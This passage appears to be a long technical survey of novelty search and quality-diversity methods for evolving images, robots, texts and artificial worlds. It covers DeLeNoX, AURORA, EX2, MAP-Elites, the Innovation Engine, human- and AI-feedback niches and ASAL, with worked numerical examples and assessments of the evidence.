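The network is an autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, compresses an image into a few numbers, and its second half rebuilds an approximation of the image from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, so the numbers come to record whatever varies most among the training images. DeLeNoX used 64 numbers and randomly deleted input pixels during training, which pushes the network to learn overall shapes rather than copy single pixels.

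Each round has two phases. In the exploration phase, novelty search evolves CPPNs that draw black spaceships on a 49 by 49 pixel grid. It scores each ship by its average distance from its 20 nearest neighbours, measured in the 64 features. A hundred searches run for 50 generations each, and each contributes its ten most novel ships. In the transformation phase, the autoencoder trains on these 1,000 ships, and its new features define distance in the next round.

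Liapis and colleagues ran six rounds in which they retrained the features, then six more with the initial features fixed. Those initial features had been learned from simple V-shaped ships and mostly detected diagonal edges. With retraining, curves appeared in the second round and jagged edges and spikes later. The ships evolved with fixed features remained much simpler, although their CPPNs grew just as large. Apparently, the fixed features did little to reward the more complex shapes that the larger networks could produce.

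The comparison rests on the researchers' own inspection of the pictures and on diversity scores from the system's own features, with no outside judges. Liapis and colleagues acknowledge that results are hard to evaluate when the system isn't meant to match human taste. They also found that, through the third round, each set of features usually gave its highest diversity score to the ships evolved with it. Later sets did not, perhaps because 64 numbers were too few to describe the more complicated shapes.

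AURORA applies a similar idea to robots. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (Cully, 2019) introduced it, and *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) extended it. In one task, a six-legged robot walks for three seconds and a camera above it takes a 64 by 64 pixel colour picture, which is 12,288 numbers. An encoder reduces the picture to a short description of the robot's behaviour. AURORA adds the robot's controller to an archive if this description is far enough from the nearest one already there. Unlike plain novelty search, it also keeps the better performers among similar candidates.

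The encoder trains on everything in the archive, for example after iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and 150. The gaps between updates grow because most of the unfamiliar pictures come early. After each update, the program recalculates every description in the archive, since the updated encoder would describe the same picture with different numbers. DeLeNoX avoids that step by emptying its archive every round and training a new autoencoder, whereas AURORA keeps training the same one.

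A learned description also has no natural unit. A distance of 0.5 may be large after one training update and small after the next, so no fixed threshold for entering the archive will do. Grillotti and Cully choose a target size for the archive instead and adjust the threshold *d* continually:

new *d* = old *d* × [1 + *K* × (archive size − target size)].

If *K* is 0.0001, for instance, an archive with 500 too many entries raises the threshold by 5%. Lehman and Stanley's moving threshold served much the same purpose, although their distances had a fixed meaning.

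The test of AURORA is more informative than that of DeLeNoX, because the researchers measured diversity in a way the search did not use. They divided the possible final positions of each robot, or of the puck it pushed, into 1,600 cells and counted how many the archive covered. AURORA received only pictures or paths that contained these positions, not the positions themselves. Grillotti and Cully report that it performed about as well as searches that used the final position as a hand-made description. It also found more variety in other respects. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, two paths that end in the same place have the same hand-made description, while AURORA's description covers the whole path.

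*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) supports this with a separate comparison, in which AURORA performed almost as well as MAP-Elites with its hand-made description. The method is still in use. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compresses each candidate's experience into six numbers this way and retrains the encoder 31 times in 4,000 generations. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) uses distance in learned features as its only reward and, after the search, clusters the archive to give the user a manageable set of behaviours.

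Some systems combine learned and hand-chosen measures. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026), a search through artificial worlds, adds a score from image embeddings to a novelty score from hand-chosen statistics, because the statistics miss shape, colour and spatial arrangement.

### Novelty as ease of separation

A classifier can measure novelty without an explicit distance measure if it is trained to distinguish one new item from all the earlier ones. If it does this easily, the item is probably unlike anything in the record, and if it keeps confusing the item with earlier ones, the item is probably familiar. *EX2* (Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine, 2017) developed this idea for reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The method adds a novelty bonus to the task's own reward, so that the agent explores even when the task rarely gives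 reward. Unlike evolutionary search, it has no population or breeding.

Suppose the agent reaches a state *x*, such as a particular view of a room, and let *p* be the share of its stored past states that are identical to *x*. The training set is half copies of *x*, labelled "new", and half past states, labelled "old". Out of 2,000 examples, 1,000 are copies of *x*, and 1,000*p* of the past states look exactly the same. The classifier can't tell these apart, so its best possible output for *x* is the fraction of them that carry the label "new":

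*D*(*x*) = 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,000*p*) = 1 / (1 + *p*).

Maximizing the training objective gives the same answer. The part that depends on *x* is log *D* + *p* log(1 − *D*), which is greatest when 1/*D* = *p*/(1 − *D*), so *D* = 1/(1 + *p*).

If a quarter of the past states are identical to *x*, the ideal output is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If only one in 1,000 is, the output is 0.999. All outputs lie between 0.5 and 1, and those for rare states are close together. Fu and colleagues therefore convert the outputs back into shares with *p* = (1 − *D*)/*D* and use −log *p* as the bonus. The common state then gets a bonus of about 1.4 and the rare one about 6.9. The conversion also magnifies errors. An output of 0.9999 instead of 0.999 would give a share of one in 10,000 and a bonus of 9.2.

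Images rarely repeat exactly, so almost every *p* is zero and a perfect classifier would output 1 for every new image, which is useless as a reward. The method works only if the classifier sometimes confuses similar images. Fu and colleagues add noise to the classifier's internal description of each image and penalise it for passing on more information than it needs. Too little noise makes every new image look novel, and too much makes them all look the same. The noise level therefore acts as the distance measure, because it determines how similar two images must be to count as the same.

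Training a separate classifier for every state would be slow, so one version uses a single network that takes the new state as an extra input and compares other states with it. The researchers tested this version on a first-person maze in the video game Doom, where the agent has to pass through eight rooms to reach the goal. It scored 0.79, compared with 0.44 for the best rival method and 0.25 with no novelty bonus. On two of three Atari games, it came close to a rival that uses an autoencoder to count states, and on the third it scored 900 to the rival's 445. These scores measure task completion, so they are better evidence of exploration than of how long the agent would keep finding new things.

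In an evolutionary search, the archive would replace the stored states and each candidate would replace *x*. The arrangement resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and a second, the classifier, is trained to tell them from real ones. But the image-making network is rewarded when the classifier mistakes its images for real ones, whereas a candidate would be rewarded when the classifier can easily tell it from the archive.

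### A target that recedes

A fixed classifier gives a picture of a leaf the same score throughout a run, but under a novelty reward the leaf's score depends on what the search has found so far. If leaves go from one in 1,000 of the stored items to a quarter of them, the bonus in the example above drops from 6.9 to 1.4 for the same leaf and the same rule. Novelty is therefore a dynamic fitness, like the judgement of a person who values another butterfly less after breeding nine of them.

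An evaluator's errors also affect the two rewards differently. When a likeness search finds a pattern that the classifier misclassifies as a face, the pattern keeps scoring highly and its descendants take over the population. A novelty search rewards a meaningless pattern only until the archive fills up with similar ones. That protection fails if the pattern has endless variants that the distance measure treats as different, as static does when the measure compares pixels.

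The search can reward a candidate for differing from earlier ones only if the archive still holds them. In one test, Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries, with each new entry overwriting the oldest, and the search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. DeLeNoX keeps no archive from one round to the next, and two of the six sample ships from its last round were simple shapes again, which Liapis and colleagues attribute to the lack of a long-term memory. *Evolving Many Worlds* has an option to clear its archive once it holds so many earlier discoveries that little still counts as new.

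### Attraction to noise

A search that rewards novelty can end up producing noise, because anything unpredictable differs from everything before it. An agent rewarded for unfamiliar views could collect that reward indefinitely by watching television static. In image evolution, a genome that produces fine random texture could likewise keep scoring as novel.

Lehman and Stanley reply that the search should exhaust simple, regular behaviours before it reaches chaotic ones, because NEAT starts with very small networks and chaotic behaviour generally requires large ones. Their test with 400 numbers fits this, since the search still solved the maze even though a description that long leaves plenty of room for meaningless variation. But this would only delay the noise, which is enough for a search that stops at a solution and less so for one meant to run indefinitely.

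Learned features offer some protection against rewarding noise as novel, because noise is hard to compress. Consider an autoencoder that compresses each frame into a code of 64 numbers. In static, each pixel varies independently, so one number can account for very little of the variation. A shape that grows or shifts changes hundreds of pixels together, so the autoencoder reduces its error most by encoding shapes. Frames of static therefore tend to get similar codes.

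Rewarding the autoencoder's error itself removes the protection against static. Grillotti and Cully tested a version of AURORA that favours parents with a high reconstruction error, which they call surprise. An autoencoder always reconstructs static badly, so this rule would always favour static in a search that can produce it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity rewards a reduction in error instead of the error itself. As Liapis and colleagues explain it, an observer finds something interesting if studying it makes similar things easier to compress. For example, if a blank image takes 10 bits to store before and after training, a frame of static takes 10,000 both times, and a new type of spaceship drops from 3,000 bits to 1,200, the reward is 1,800 for the spaceship and zero for the other two. DeLeNoX follows the theory only in part, because it rewards distance and assumes that training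 on varied ships will also improve the autoencoder the most. Liapis and colleagues consider this likely for spaceships but did not measure it.

Another remedy from reinforcement learning is to ignore whatever the agent can't influence. Fu and colleagues describe a method by Pathak and others that learns its features by predicting which action the agent took between two states. Static on a television doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so the features should leave it out. Fu and colleagues object that such features also miss new events the agent didn't cause. The remedy doesn't apply to evolved pictures, because they involve no actions.

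These experiments provide little evidence of how well learned features resist noise, because noise was hardly possible in them. DeLeNoX's encoding allows at most one black bar in each column of pixels, and its rules reject any ship with disconnected pieces, so it could not have drawn static whatever its autoencoder had learned. AURORA used overhead images of robots in simple simulated scenes. A fairer test would let the search draw anything and count how often it drew static.

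A measure that ignored all noise would still have the problem of the unenclosed maze, where the robots' stopping places were orderly but the differences between them didn't matter. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) addresses this by biasing AURORA's learned description towards behaviours that help with a chosen task. Differences that are useless for the task then count for less, but the method requires someone to choose the task first.

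## Keeping the best candidate of every class

A likeness reward pulls a population towards one kind of result, while a novelty reward favours differences even when they are of no interest. Quality-diversity search combines the two by dividing the possible results into niches and keeping the best candidate found so far in each. Candidates compete only within their own niche, which raises quality while preserving variety.

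### One winner per cell

MAP-Elites, short for multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites, is a simple algorithm of this type. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, gave the first detailed description. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features in which the results should vary. For a robot, performance might be speed, and the features might be height and weight. The user then cuts each feature into ranges, which gives a grid of cells. The program:

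1. creates a number of random genomes, measures each one and places it in its cell, keeping only the best if several land in the same cell;
2. picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of its genome by mutation, crossover or both;
3. measures the performance and features of the offspring;
4. puts the offspring in its cell if the cell is empty or if the offspring outperforms the occupant, which it then deletes;
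5. repeats from step 2 until the time or computing budget runs out.

Suppose a robot of height 4 and weight 7 walks at 1 metre per second, and a mutation produces one of height 2 and weight 7 that walks at 0.6. If the cell for that height and weight is empty, the program keeps the new robot, which may then have offspring. If the cell already holds a robot that walks at 0.8, the program discards the new one. A search for speed alone would usually discard it in both cases.

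Step 2 gives the slowest robot in the grid the same chance of reproducing as the fastest, so all the selection for quality happens in step 4. The population can't collapse into near-copies of one good robot, because no two members share a cell.

Some cells may stay empty permanently, either because no robot of that height can have that weight or because the search never finds one. The program can't target a particular cell, because the genome that would land there is unknown. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of features. Six features with five ranges each make 15,625 cells, and with ten ranges each they would make a million.

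The finished grid can be more useful than any single winner. Clune's slides on robots that recover from damage describe a map of about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk, sorted by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. The map includes the extreme case in which the feet never touch the ground, and it took 40 million simulated evaluations to make. When the robot is damaged, it tries a few very different gaits from the map and takes less than two minutes to find one that works.

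### A thousand classes as niches

In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune proposed the Innovation Engine, which for pictures uses a trained network in place of features like height and weight. They hoped eventually to have a network that could recognise interesting differences in any domain, but the simpler version they built used an ordinary image classifier.

*Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (Lehman, Risi and Clune, 2016) summarises how the image-generating Innovation Engine worked. The genomes were CPPNs, as on Picbreeder. The niches were the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and fitness within a niche was the classifier's confidence that the image belonged to that category. One run therefore produced up to 1,000 champions.

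Standard MAP-Elites assigns each candidate to one cell and scores it separately. For example, a robot's height and weight determine its cell, and its speed is its score. An image instead gets 1,000 confidences from the classifier, one per class, and the program compares each with the current record for that class. These confidences determine both which cells the image belongs in and how good it is. One image can therefore hold several cells, and the first image can hold all of them.

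Filling every niche is therefore no achievement here. When a classifier divides a total confidence of 1 among a thousand classes, the average is 0.001, so an early champion may hold the "parachute" niche with a confidence of about that size. What matters is the classifier's confidence in each champion, and researchers often add these values up into a QD-score. A team at the University of Oslo evolved sounds with 500 classes as niches and reached a QD-score of about 300 out of a possible 500. That is an average confidence of about 0.6, although the total would be the same if 300 classes had perfect champions and the other 200 had none.

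This arrangement also discourages repetition, even with a fixed classifier, whereas a plain likeness reward does not. A second butterfly enters the archive only if it is better than the first or is the best example so far of another class.

### From an umbrella to a parachute

A mutated version of one class's champion can become the champion of another class. Suppose the umbrella champion is a ribbed dome with a handle, and the parachute champion is much weaker, a pale blob on a blue background. A mutation to the umbrella's network then removes the handle and stretches the ribs into long lines below the dome.

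| Image | Confidence: umbrella | Confidence: parachute |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella champion | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Parachute champion | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Mutated copy of the umbrella | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The mutated copy scores 0.35 as an umbrella, below its parent's 0.71, so the parent stays in the umbrella niche. But the copy scores 0.40 as a parachute, above the pale blob's 0.22, so the program deletes the blob and makes the copy the parachute champion. From then on, whenever the program picks the parachute niche, it mutates this ribbed dome with hanging lines, which may need only a better background to reach 0.8.

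Separate searches for umbrellas and parachutes would have missed this route. The umbrella search would have rejected the copy for scoring half as much as its parent, and the parachute search would have dropped the umbrella long before that, because its parachute score of 0.04 was well below the blob's. The intermediate image survives only because the archive keeps the best image of every class at each step.

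Researchers call such moves goal switching, and people make them too. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a Picbreeder user who is breeding an image of an egg, sees a teapot among the offspring and decides to pursue that instead. The user has to notice the opportunity, whereas MAP-Elites compares every new image with the best one so far in each class.

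Checking an image against every class takes little computation, because a classifier computes all its confidences in one pass. If 2.5 million images were split among 1,000 separate searches, each class would get 2,500 attempts, whereas in a joint search all 2.5 million images are attempts at every class. Most of these attempts are hopeless, though, and a joint search has little to gain from goal switching if its classes have nothing in common. For example, an image of a grocery store is probably not much help in evolving an image of a starfish.

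### Evidence that switching helps

Comparing MAP-Elites with a separate search for each class is the direct test of goal switching. Mouret and Clune report that the 2015 Innovation Engine study made this comparison and that MAP-Elites found higher-performing images in each cell. Performance here means the classifier's confidence, so the result shows that goal switching helps a search raise that confidence, but not whether people would recognise more of the images.

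*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, used the same combination of MAP-Elites and an ImageNet classifier. It reports, without giving the data, that using MAP-Elites instead of single-target evolution did not affect its results. This is compatible with one method reaching higher scores than the other, because the paper was about images that score highly while remaining unrecognisable to people, and a search doesn't need to be especially efficient to find some.

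*Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) offers separate evidence on the mechanism. Its algorithm, MOVE, evolves images for 14 objectives at once and keeps champions in bins, each for a different subset of the objectives. With only 50 champions, it beat a simple single-objective search. The analysis found that this performance depended on parents in one bin producing offspring that won another, which is also how the umbrella emerged in a different archive.

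Results are more mixed for searches that try to recreate known Picbreeder images. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports that evolution towards a single such image fails, and that adding quality-diversity search helps. But gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the error, works well if someone has fixed the network's structure beforehand. So a fixed target can sometimes guide a search successfully, and part of the difficulty comes from combining it with random mutation and networks that have to grow.

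There are few human judgements of the original images. Lehman and colleagues write that many resembled creative depictions of real objects, and that the work won an award at a competitive university art show. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on classifiers, gives an acceptance rate of 35.5% for a contest that took such pictures, but counts them among the images that people can't recognise. Neither the award nor the acceptance rate settles whether people can recognise what the images show, because an art jury can admire a picture without knowing what it is supposed to be.

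### Objects judged from six sides

Lehman and colleagues asked people the question more directly after extending the Innovation Engine to solid objects. Their CPPNs take a position in space and output the density and colour of the material there. The program queries the network at the 8,000 points of a 20 by 20 by 20 grid and wraps a surface around the dense region. It then renders the object from six directions, 45 degrees apart, and passes the pictures to a classifier trained only on ordinary photographs.

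The fitness for each class is the product of the six confidences. An object with a confidence of 0.9 in all six views scores 0.9⁶, or 0.53. If one of the six falls to 0.1, the score drops to 0.06, although the average confidence is still 0.77. A shape like Chu's elephant head, which works from only one angle, would therefore score close to zero. The check is not quite complete, because a full turn in 45-degree steps has eight views and the program uses only six.

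The researchers also let the search control the lighting, the shininess of the surface and the colour of the background, using seven extra numbers in each genome. They reasoned that a classifier trained on photographs may recognise a fish only against blue, since fish usually appear in water. The classifier's confidence in an object evidently does depend partly on the background. In ten short runs of 70,000 evaluations each, an evolvable background raised confidence significantly, but evolvable lighting did not.

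ImageNet's categories are very specific, and earlier work had found it hard to evolve particular breeds of dog. Lehman and colleagues therefore added broader niches, such as one for dogs in general. An image's score in a broad niche is the sum of its confidences for all the categories in that niche. An image that gets 0.02 for each of ten breeds is a poor example of any breed but scores 0.2 as a dog, which gives evolution a starting point.

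The other change directs effort away from unproductive niches. Each niche's chance of supplying the next parent is proportional to a counter that starts at 10. The counter drops by one when an offspring from that niche fails to win any niche, and returns to 10 when one succeeds. Both changes helped, but the counters helped more than the broader niches.

In the main comparison, with ten runs of 250,000 evaluations per method, the version with all the improvements beat the version with only the rendering changes, which beat the original. The researchers then made one long run of each improved version, with 2.5 million evaluations, which took around three weeks on a gaming laptop. With all the improvements, 18.2% of niches ended with an average confidence above 0.85, compared with 15.1% for the rendering changes alone. The researchers acknowledge that a single run of each can't establish that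 difference. In both runs, more than four in five niches did not reach that level. Niches for dog breeds and complicated things such as a grocery store often stopped improving early.

The scoring rule shaped the successful objects. Goblets, joysticks and bubbles are round, which is the easiest way to look right from every direction. The banana, ice lolly and matchstick objects each contain several copies of the item, because repetition raised the classifier's confidence. The search also produced less regular shapes, including conches, masks and a Dalmatian.

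Twenty-three people, recruited through social media, then answered 20 questions. Each question named a class and asked them to rank three pictures by how much they resembled it:

- an object that the classifier assigned to the class with a confidence above 0.95;
- an object to which it gave a confidence of about 0.2;
- an object evolved for some other class.

Participants ranked the first two significantly higher than the third, which did not come first in any question. The participants took no part in selection, so they serve as a held-out evaluator. Their answers show that the classifier's confidence is related to what people see.

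The test was lenient, though. When asked for a starfish, a person might rank a vaguely star-shaped lump above a goblet but not call it a starfish unprompted. The questions covered only the one-fifth of niches in which the search had succeeded by its own measure, and the high-confidence pictures showed each object from its best angle.

Lehman and colleagues also had five objects 3D-printed and gave photographs of them to the same classifier. Its first guess for the starfish was correct. For the mushroom, its first guess was a bolete, which is a kind of mushroom, and the right answer ranked sixth. It took the jellyfish for a conch and the hammerhead shark for a hammer, ranking the right answers fifth and eighth. For the goldfinch, the closest guesses the researchers mention are a lorikeet, in fifth place, and a hummingbird, in ninth. Some of what the classifier responds to therefore survives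 printing, but the test does not show how other observers would see the objects, because the same network had guided the search.

### What the list leaves out

The Innovation Engine relies on its classes matching the distinctions its user cares about, and ImageNet's classes do so only partly. They include more than a hundred breeds of dog but no ghosts, which were popular on Picbreeder. An image that evolved to look like a ghost could stay in the archive only as the best example of some other class, perhaps lampshades, and the program would delete it as soon as a better example of that class appeared.

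The archive also holds only one candidate per class. A realistic butterfly and a very abstract one compete for the same niche, and the archive keeps whichever one the classifier labels with more confidence. For a user who cares mostly about style, the archive would lack nearly all of the interesting variety, however high its QD-score.

Each class is also defined by what the classifier learned from its photographs. Vice's *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations* mentions a well-known case from Google's Deep Dream, a program that exaggerates what a network detects in a picture, in which the dumbbells had disembodied arms attached. A niche for dumbbells would presumably favour images with arms too.

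Lehman and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Using a distinction from Margaret Boden, a philosopher of creativity, they say that the system explores a space without transforming it, because its criterion for what is interesting stays fixed. They suggest running novelty search on the classifier's internal features instead of its labels, so that an object could count as new without belonging to any class. According to Vice, Clune thinks the real breakthrough would come from networks that learn without labels. AURORA and DeLeNoX already learned that way, but networks trained without labels on photographs of shoes on coloured backgrounds might well learn mostly about the backgrounds.

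### Niches from people's comparisons

People can say which differences matter to them even when they can't list the classes. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023), Ding, Zhang and colleagues learn the dimensions of the archive from human similarity judgements. A person sees three candidates and says whether the first is more like the second or the third. This is much easier than naming the features that distinguish pictures, and it requires no common scale.

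A model then learns to place each candidate so that its distances agree with the answers. If *d* is the distance between two candidates in the model's embedding and a person has said that A is more like B than like C, a standard training penalty is

max(0, *m* + *d*(A, B) − *d*(A, C)),

where *m* is a margin by which the more similar pair should be closer. Suppose *m* is 0.5, and the untrained model puts A and B 1.2 apart and A and C 0.9 apart. The penalty is 0.8, and training reduces it by pulling B towards A and pushing C away. Once the distances are 0.6 and 1.4, the penalty is zero and this answer has no further influence.

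If people consistently group the shoes by type, the embedding comes to separate boots from sandals regardless of background. The program cuts the embedding's dimensions into ranges, just as it would with height and weight, and runs quality-diversity search on the resulting cells. The human judgements affect only what counts as a different kind, and a separate score decides which candidate is best within each cell.

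Ding and colleagues report that this approach outperformed existing methods that discover diversity without human input and compared well with quality-diversity search using hand-made measures. It also made the results of a text-to-image generator substantially more varied. The hand-made measures were the harder benchmark, because a designer already knew which features mattered in those tasks, while the approach had to learn equally useful measures from comparisons alone.

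A second team proposed much the same idea in *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023). Its method, DivHF, learns a description of behaviour from human feedback and passes it to MAP-Elites. In tests on QDax, a suite of quality-diversity problems, the learned description matched human requirements much better than one learned from the data alone, and the final solutions were more diverse by the same human standard. This is expected, since DivHF was trained on that standard. The result shows that the feedback affected the archive, but it is weaker evidence that people with different preferences would value the extra variety.

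Both methods require a choice of distinctions. The first makes that choice through a list of labels and the second through a set of comparisons, so the second method's model can learn only from differences that appeared in those comparisons. If none of the shoes people compared had wheels, their answers give little indication of how far a roller skate should be from a boot.

### A language model as sorter and judge

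For written work, a language model can both assign each text to a niche and score it. Bradley and colleagues developed this approach in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), with tasks that included writing opinions and short stories. The language model also performs mutation, writing a new text from examples in the archive.

Suppose the archive sorts stories by genre, from romance to horror, in ten equal ranges. The program prompts the model to classify a new story's genre and uses the probability of "horror" to place it. A probability of 0.83 puts the story in the ninth range. The program then prompts the model to judge whether the story is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the story's fitness. If the ninth range holds a story with a fitness of 0.6 and the new one gets 0.7, the new one replaces it. To sort stories by whether they end happily or tragically instead, the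 user would need to change only the genre question.

This is much less rigid than ImageNet's list, since people can search along any distinction they can put into words. Someone still has to think of the distinction, though, and one network now does three jobs. If it is biased toward florid prose, it may both write such prose and score it highly, so that selection doesn't remove it.

For that reason, the human evaluation matters more here than it would in a search with independent parts. Evaluators scored each text for quality and chose the label that fitted it best, without knowing which method had produced it. The texts came from the full method, simpler baselines and, for the opinions, a version that used embeddings to measure diversity. Bradley and colleagues report that their method covered more of the chosen range with good texts than searches without quality-diversity did, and that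 the model's judgements agreed reasonably well with people's. However, the evaluators were co-authors and selected colleagues. Hiding the source of each text guards against favouritism, but people who had worked on the project may have had similar ideas to the model's designers about what makes a good story in each genre.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, a 2026 study of Picbreeder, does without a list of niches. It replaces the site's human visitors with Gemini 2.5, a model that handles both images and text, so a picture of a ghost no longer has to be scored under a fixed label such as "lampshade". The paper names the Innovation Engine as its closest predecessor and describes its own images as a "step-change" in quality and interest. It also describes the Innovation Engine as novelty search guided by distances inside a classifier, which is closer to what Nguyen, Yosinski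 and Clune hoped to build than to the thousand labelled niches they tested.

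## Pretrained models as judges of artificial worlds and tasks

Unlike a still picture, an artificial world has to run before a program can score it, and much of its interest lies in how it changes. Researchers usually design such worlds by trial and error, because it is hard to predict from the rules what thousands of interacting parts will do. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) automated the trials by having a pretrained vision model score the results. Their method, Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL), uses the same model, usually CLIP, to reward likeness to a description, novelty over time and variety among worlds.

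### Three scores from one embedding

Each search stays within a substrate, a family of simulations. A list of numbers, *θ*, selects one member by setting how the simulation starts, how each step follows from the last and, if necessary, how the program draws the result. Let *I*(*θ*, *T*) be the embedding of the image after *T* steps, and let sim be the similarity between two embeddings.

For a likeness reward, the user writes a phrase for one or more moments in the simulation. If *P*(*T*) is the embedding of the phrase for step *T*, the search looks for the *θ* with the highest value of

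average over *T* of sim(*I*(*θ*, *T*), *P*(*T*)).

This is the CLIP score that Tian and Ha used for drawings made of triangles, applied to the frames of a simulation.

To find worlds that keep changing, ASAL compares each frame with all the earlier frames of the same simulation and records the closest match. The search then looks for the *θ* with the lowest value of

average over *T* of max over *T*′ < *T* of sim(*I*(*θ*, *T*), *I*(*θ*, *T*′)).

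Kumar and colleagues' open-endedness score averages each frame's similarity to its closest earlier match, and a lower average is better. If a pattern alternates between two images with a similarity of 0.8, the closest matches from the second frame on are 0.8, 1, 1 and so on, because every later frame repeats an old one. A world whose closest matches are 0.8, 0.85 and 0.8 scores better, with an average of about 0.82.

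For variety, the search keeps a whole set of simulations and tries to push each one away from its nearest neighbour in the set. It looks for the set with the lowest value of

average over *θ* and *T* of max over *θ*′ ≠ *θ* of sim(*I*(*θ*, *T*), *I*(*θ*′, *T*)).

The second and third formulas both reward novelty, but the open-endedness score compares a world only with its own past, while the variety score compares it with other worlds. As a result, only the variety score penalises copies. Under the open-endedness score, a near-copy of a high-scoring world also scores highly, however many such copies the search has already found.

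### How the searches ran

Kumar and colleagues used a different search method for each kind of goal.

| Goal | Substrates | Search method | Size of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one phrase | Lenia, Boids, Particle Life | Sep-CMA-ES | 16 candidates, 10,000 rounds |
| Match a series of phrases | Neural cellular automata | Gradient descent | 1,000,000 steps |
| Keep changing | Life-like cellular automata | Test every rule | 262,144 rules |
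| Fill a varied set | Lenia, Boids, Particle Life | Genetic algorithm | 8,192 worlds kept, 100,000 rounds |

The Boids substrate simulates a flock of 128 bird-like objects that all steer using the same small neural network. In Particle Life, 5,000 particles of six types attract or repel one another. The other substrates are cellular automata, grids in which each cell repeatedly updates its state according to its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, a neural network computes the update.

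Sep-CMA-ES is an evolution strategy, like SNES. When the target was a single phrase, the search compared only the final frame with it, and each evaluation used one random starting state. A world could therefore get the top score for looking like a caterpillar at the last step, whatever it looked like earlier, much as Chu's elephant had to look right from only one angle.

The series of phrases removes some of that freedom. When Kumar and colleagues asked for "one cell" followed by "two cells", the search found an update rule under which a cell appears to divide. They also ran one of the rules found this way from a different starting state, and it still produced the sequence. Every calculation between the network's weights and the CLIP score was differentiable, so the program could work out directly how to change each weight, without using evolutionary search.

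The researchers judged by eye how well the results matched the phrases. When a search failed, they mostly blamed the substrate for being unable to form what the phrase described. That is plausible for Lenia, which tends to produce round shapes, but the pictures alone can't rule out a weak search or a misleading score.

They also used the scores to measure properties of the simulations. In Particle Life, they varied the number of particles and found that "a caterpillar" emerged only with at least 1,000. In a Lenia simulation, the embedding began to change more slowly at about the time the picture seemed to settle, which gives a program a simple rule for when to stop.

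### The Game of Life in the top 5%

In a Life-like cellular automaton, each cell is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. That number runs from 0 to 8, so a rule consists of nine yes-or-no choices for dead cells and nine for living ones, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules. In the most famous rule, Conway's Game of Life, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell survives if it has two or three.

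There are few enough rules to test them all. Kumar and colleagues ran each rule from 256 random starting grids of 64 by 64 cells, for 2,048 steps per run, and computed the open-endedness score from 32 moments in each run. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%.

Researchers have long valued this rule for its complex behaviour, so a useful score should rank it highly. But the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules, and one well-known example is weak evidence about the rest. Kumar and colleagues say the best-scoring rules neither settle down nor explode. These rules are also close together on their map of the rules' final states, so a list of the highest scorers may contain many similar worlds.

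They also compared a rule chosen for novelty in CLIP's embedding with one chosen for novelty in raw pixels. When plotted in CLIP's embedding, the first rule's path spread out even more than that of the Game of Life, while the second rule's path converged. This comparison favours the first rule because the search chose it for spreading out in that embedding. It doesn't measure which rule a person would find interesting for longer.

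The researchers did not try this score on their other substrates. In early experiments, novelty seemed hard to sustain in Lenia and Boids, and the researchers suspected that neural cellular automata could produce change without meaningful structure. The evidence that ASAL can search for worlds that keep changing therefore comes from one small substrate, in which the program didn't need to search selectively.

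### Variety, judged by eye

The search for a varied set began with 8,192 identical genomes. In each round, the program copied 32 genomes from the population, made small random changes to the copies and added them to the population. It then removed the least novel world 32 times, measuring novelty by the average distance to the two nearest neighbours. Over 100,000 rounds, it tried 3.2 million new worlds.

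The Lenia set included many forms that look like cells and bacteria under a microscope. The Boids set included ordinary flocking as well as groups that snake or circle. Kumar and colleagues then repeated the search with two other similarity measures and kept everything else the same. The first used DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions. The second compared the images' pixels directly. They thought CLIP gave slightly better variety than DINOv2, and that both were clearly better than the pixel comparison.

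The weak result for pixels fits the earlier example, in which every new frame of static counted as a new kind of picture. The small gap between CLIP and DINOv2 suggests that a vision model doesn't need language to measure variety, although it does need language to search for something the user describes in words, such as a caterpillar.

Kumar and colleagues call their measures "human-aligned", but they report no study in which other people rated the simulations. They rely on earlier research showing that the features of large vision models often match human judgements of similarity. Much of ASAL's output looks unlike ordinary photographs, so the match may be weaker there. Even a simple test would have helped, such as asking people which of two sets of worlds was more varied without telling them which model had selected each set.

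CLIP also receives one still image at a time, so a creature that swims and one that stays in place may look the same in any single frame. The researchers suggest using models that take video as input.

### Learning what varies in Lenia

Before ASAL, several teams had searched Lenia with models trained on Lenia's own patterns. Lenia is a cellular automaton whose cells have continuous values instead of being either alive or dead. At each step, a bell-shaped growth function uses a weighted average of the values around each cell to increase or decrease that cell's value. Some settings produce compact shapes that hold together and glide across the grid. In *Lenia*, Chan (2018) identified more than 400 "species" in 18 families, many of them found through interactive evolution.

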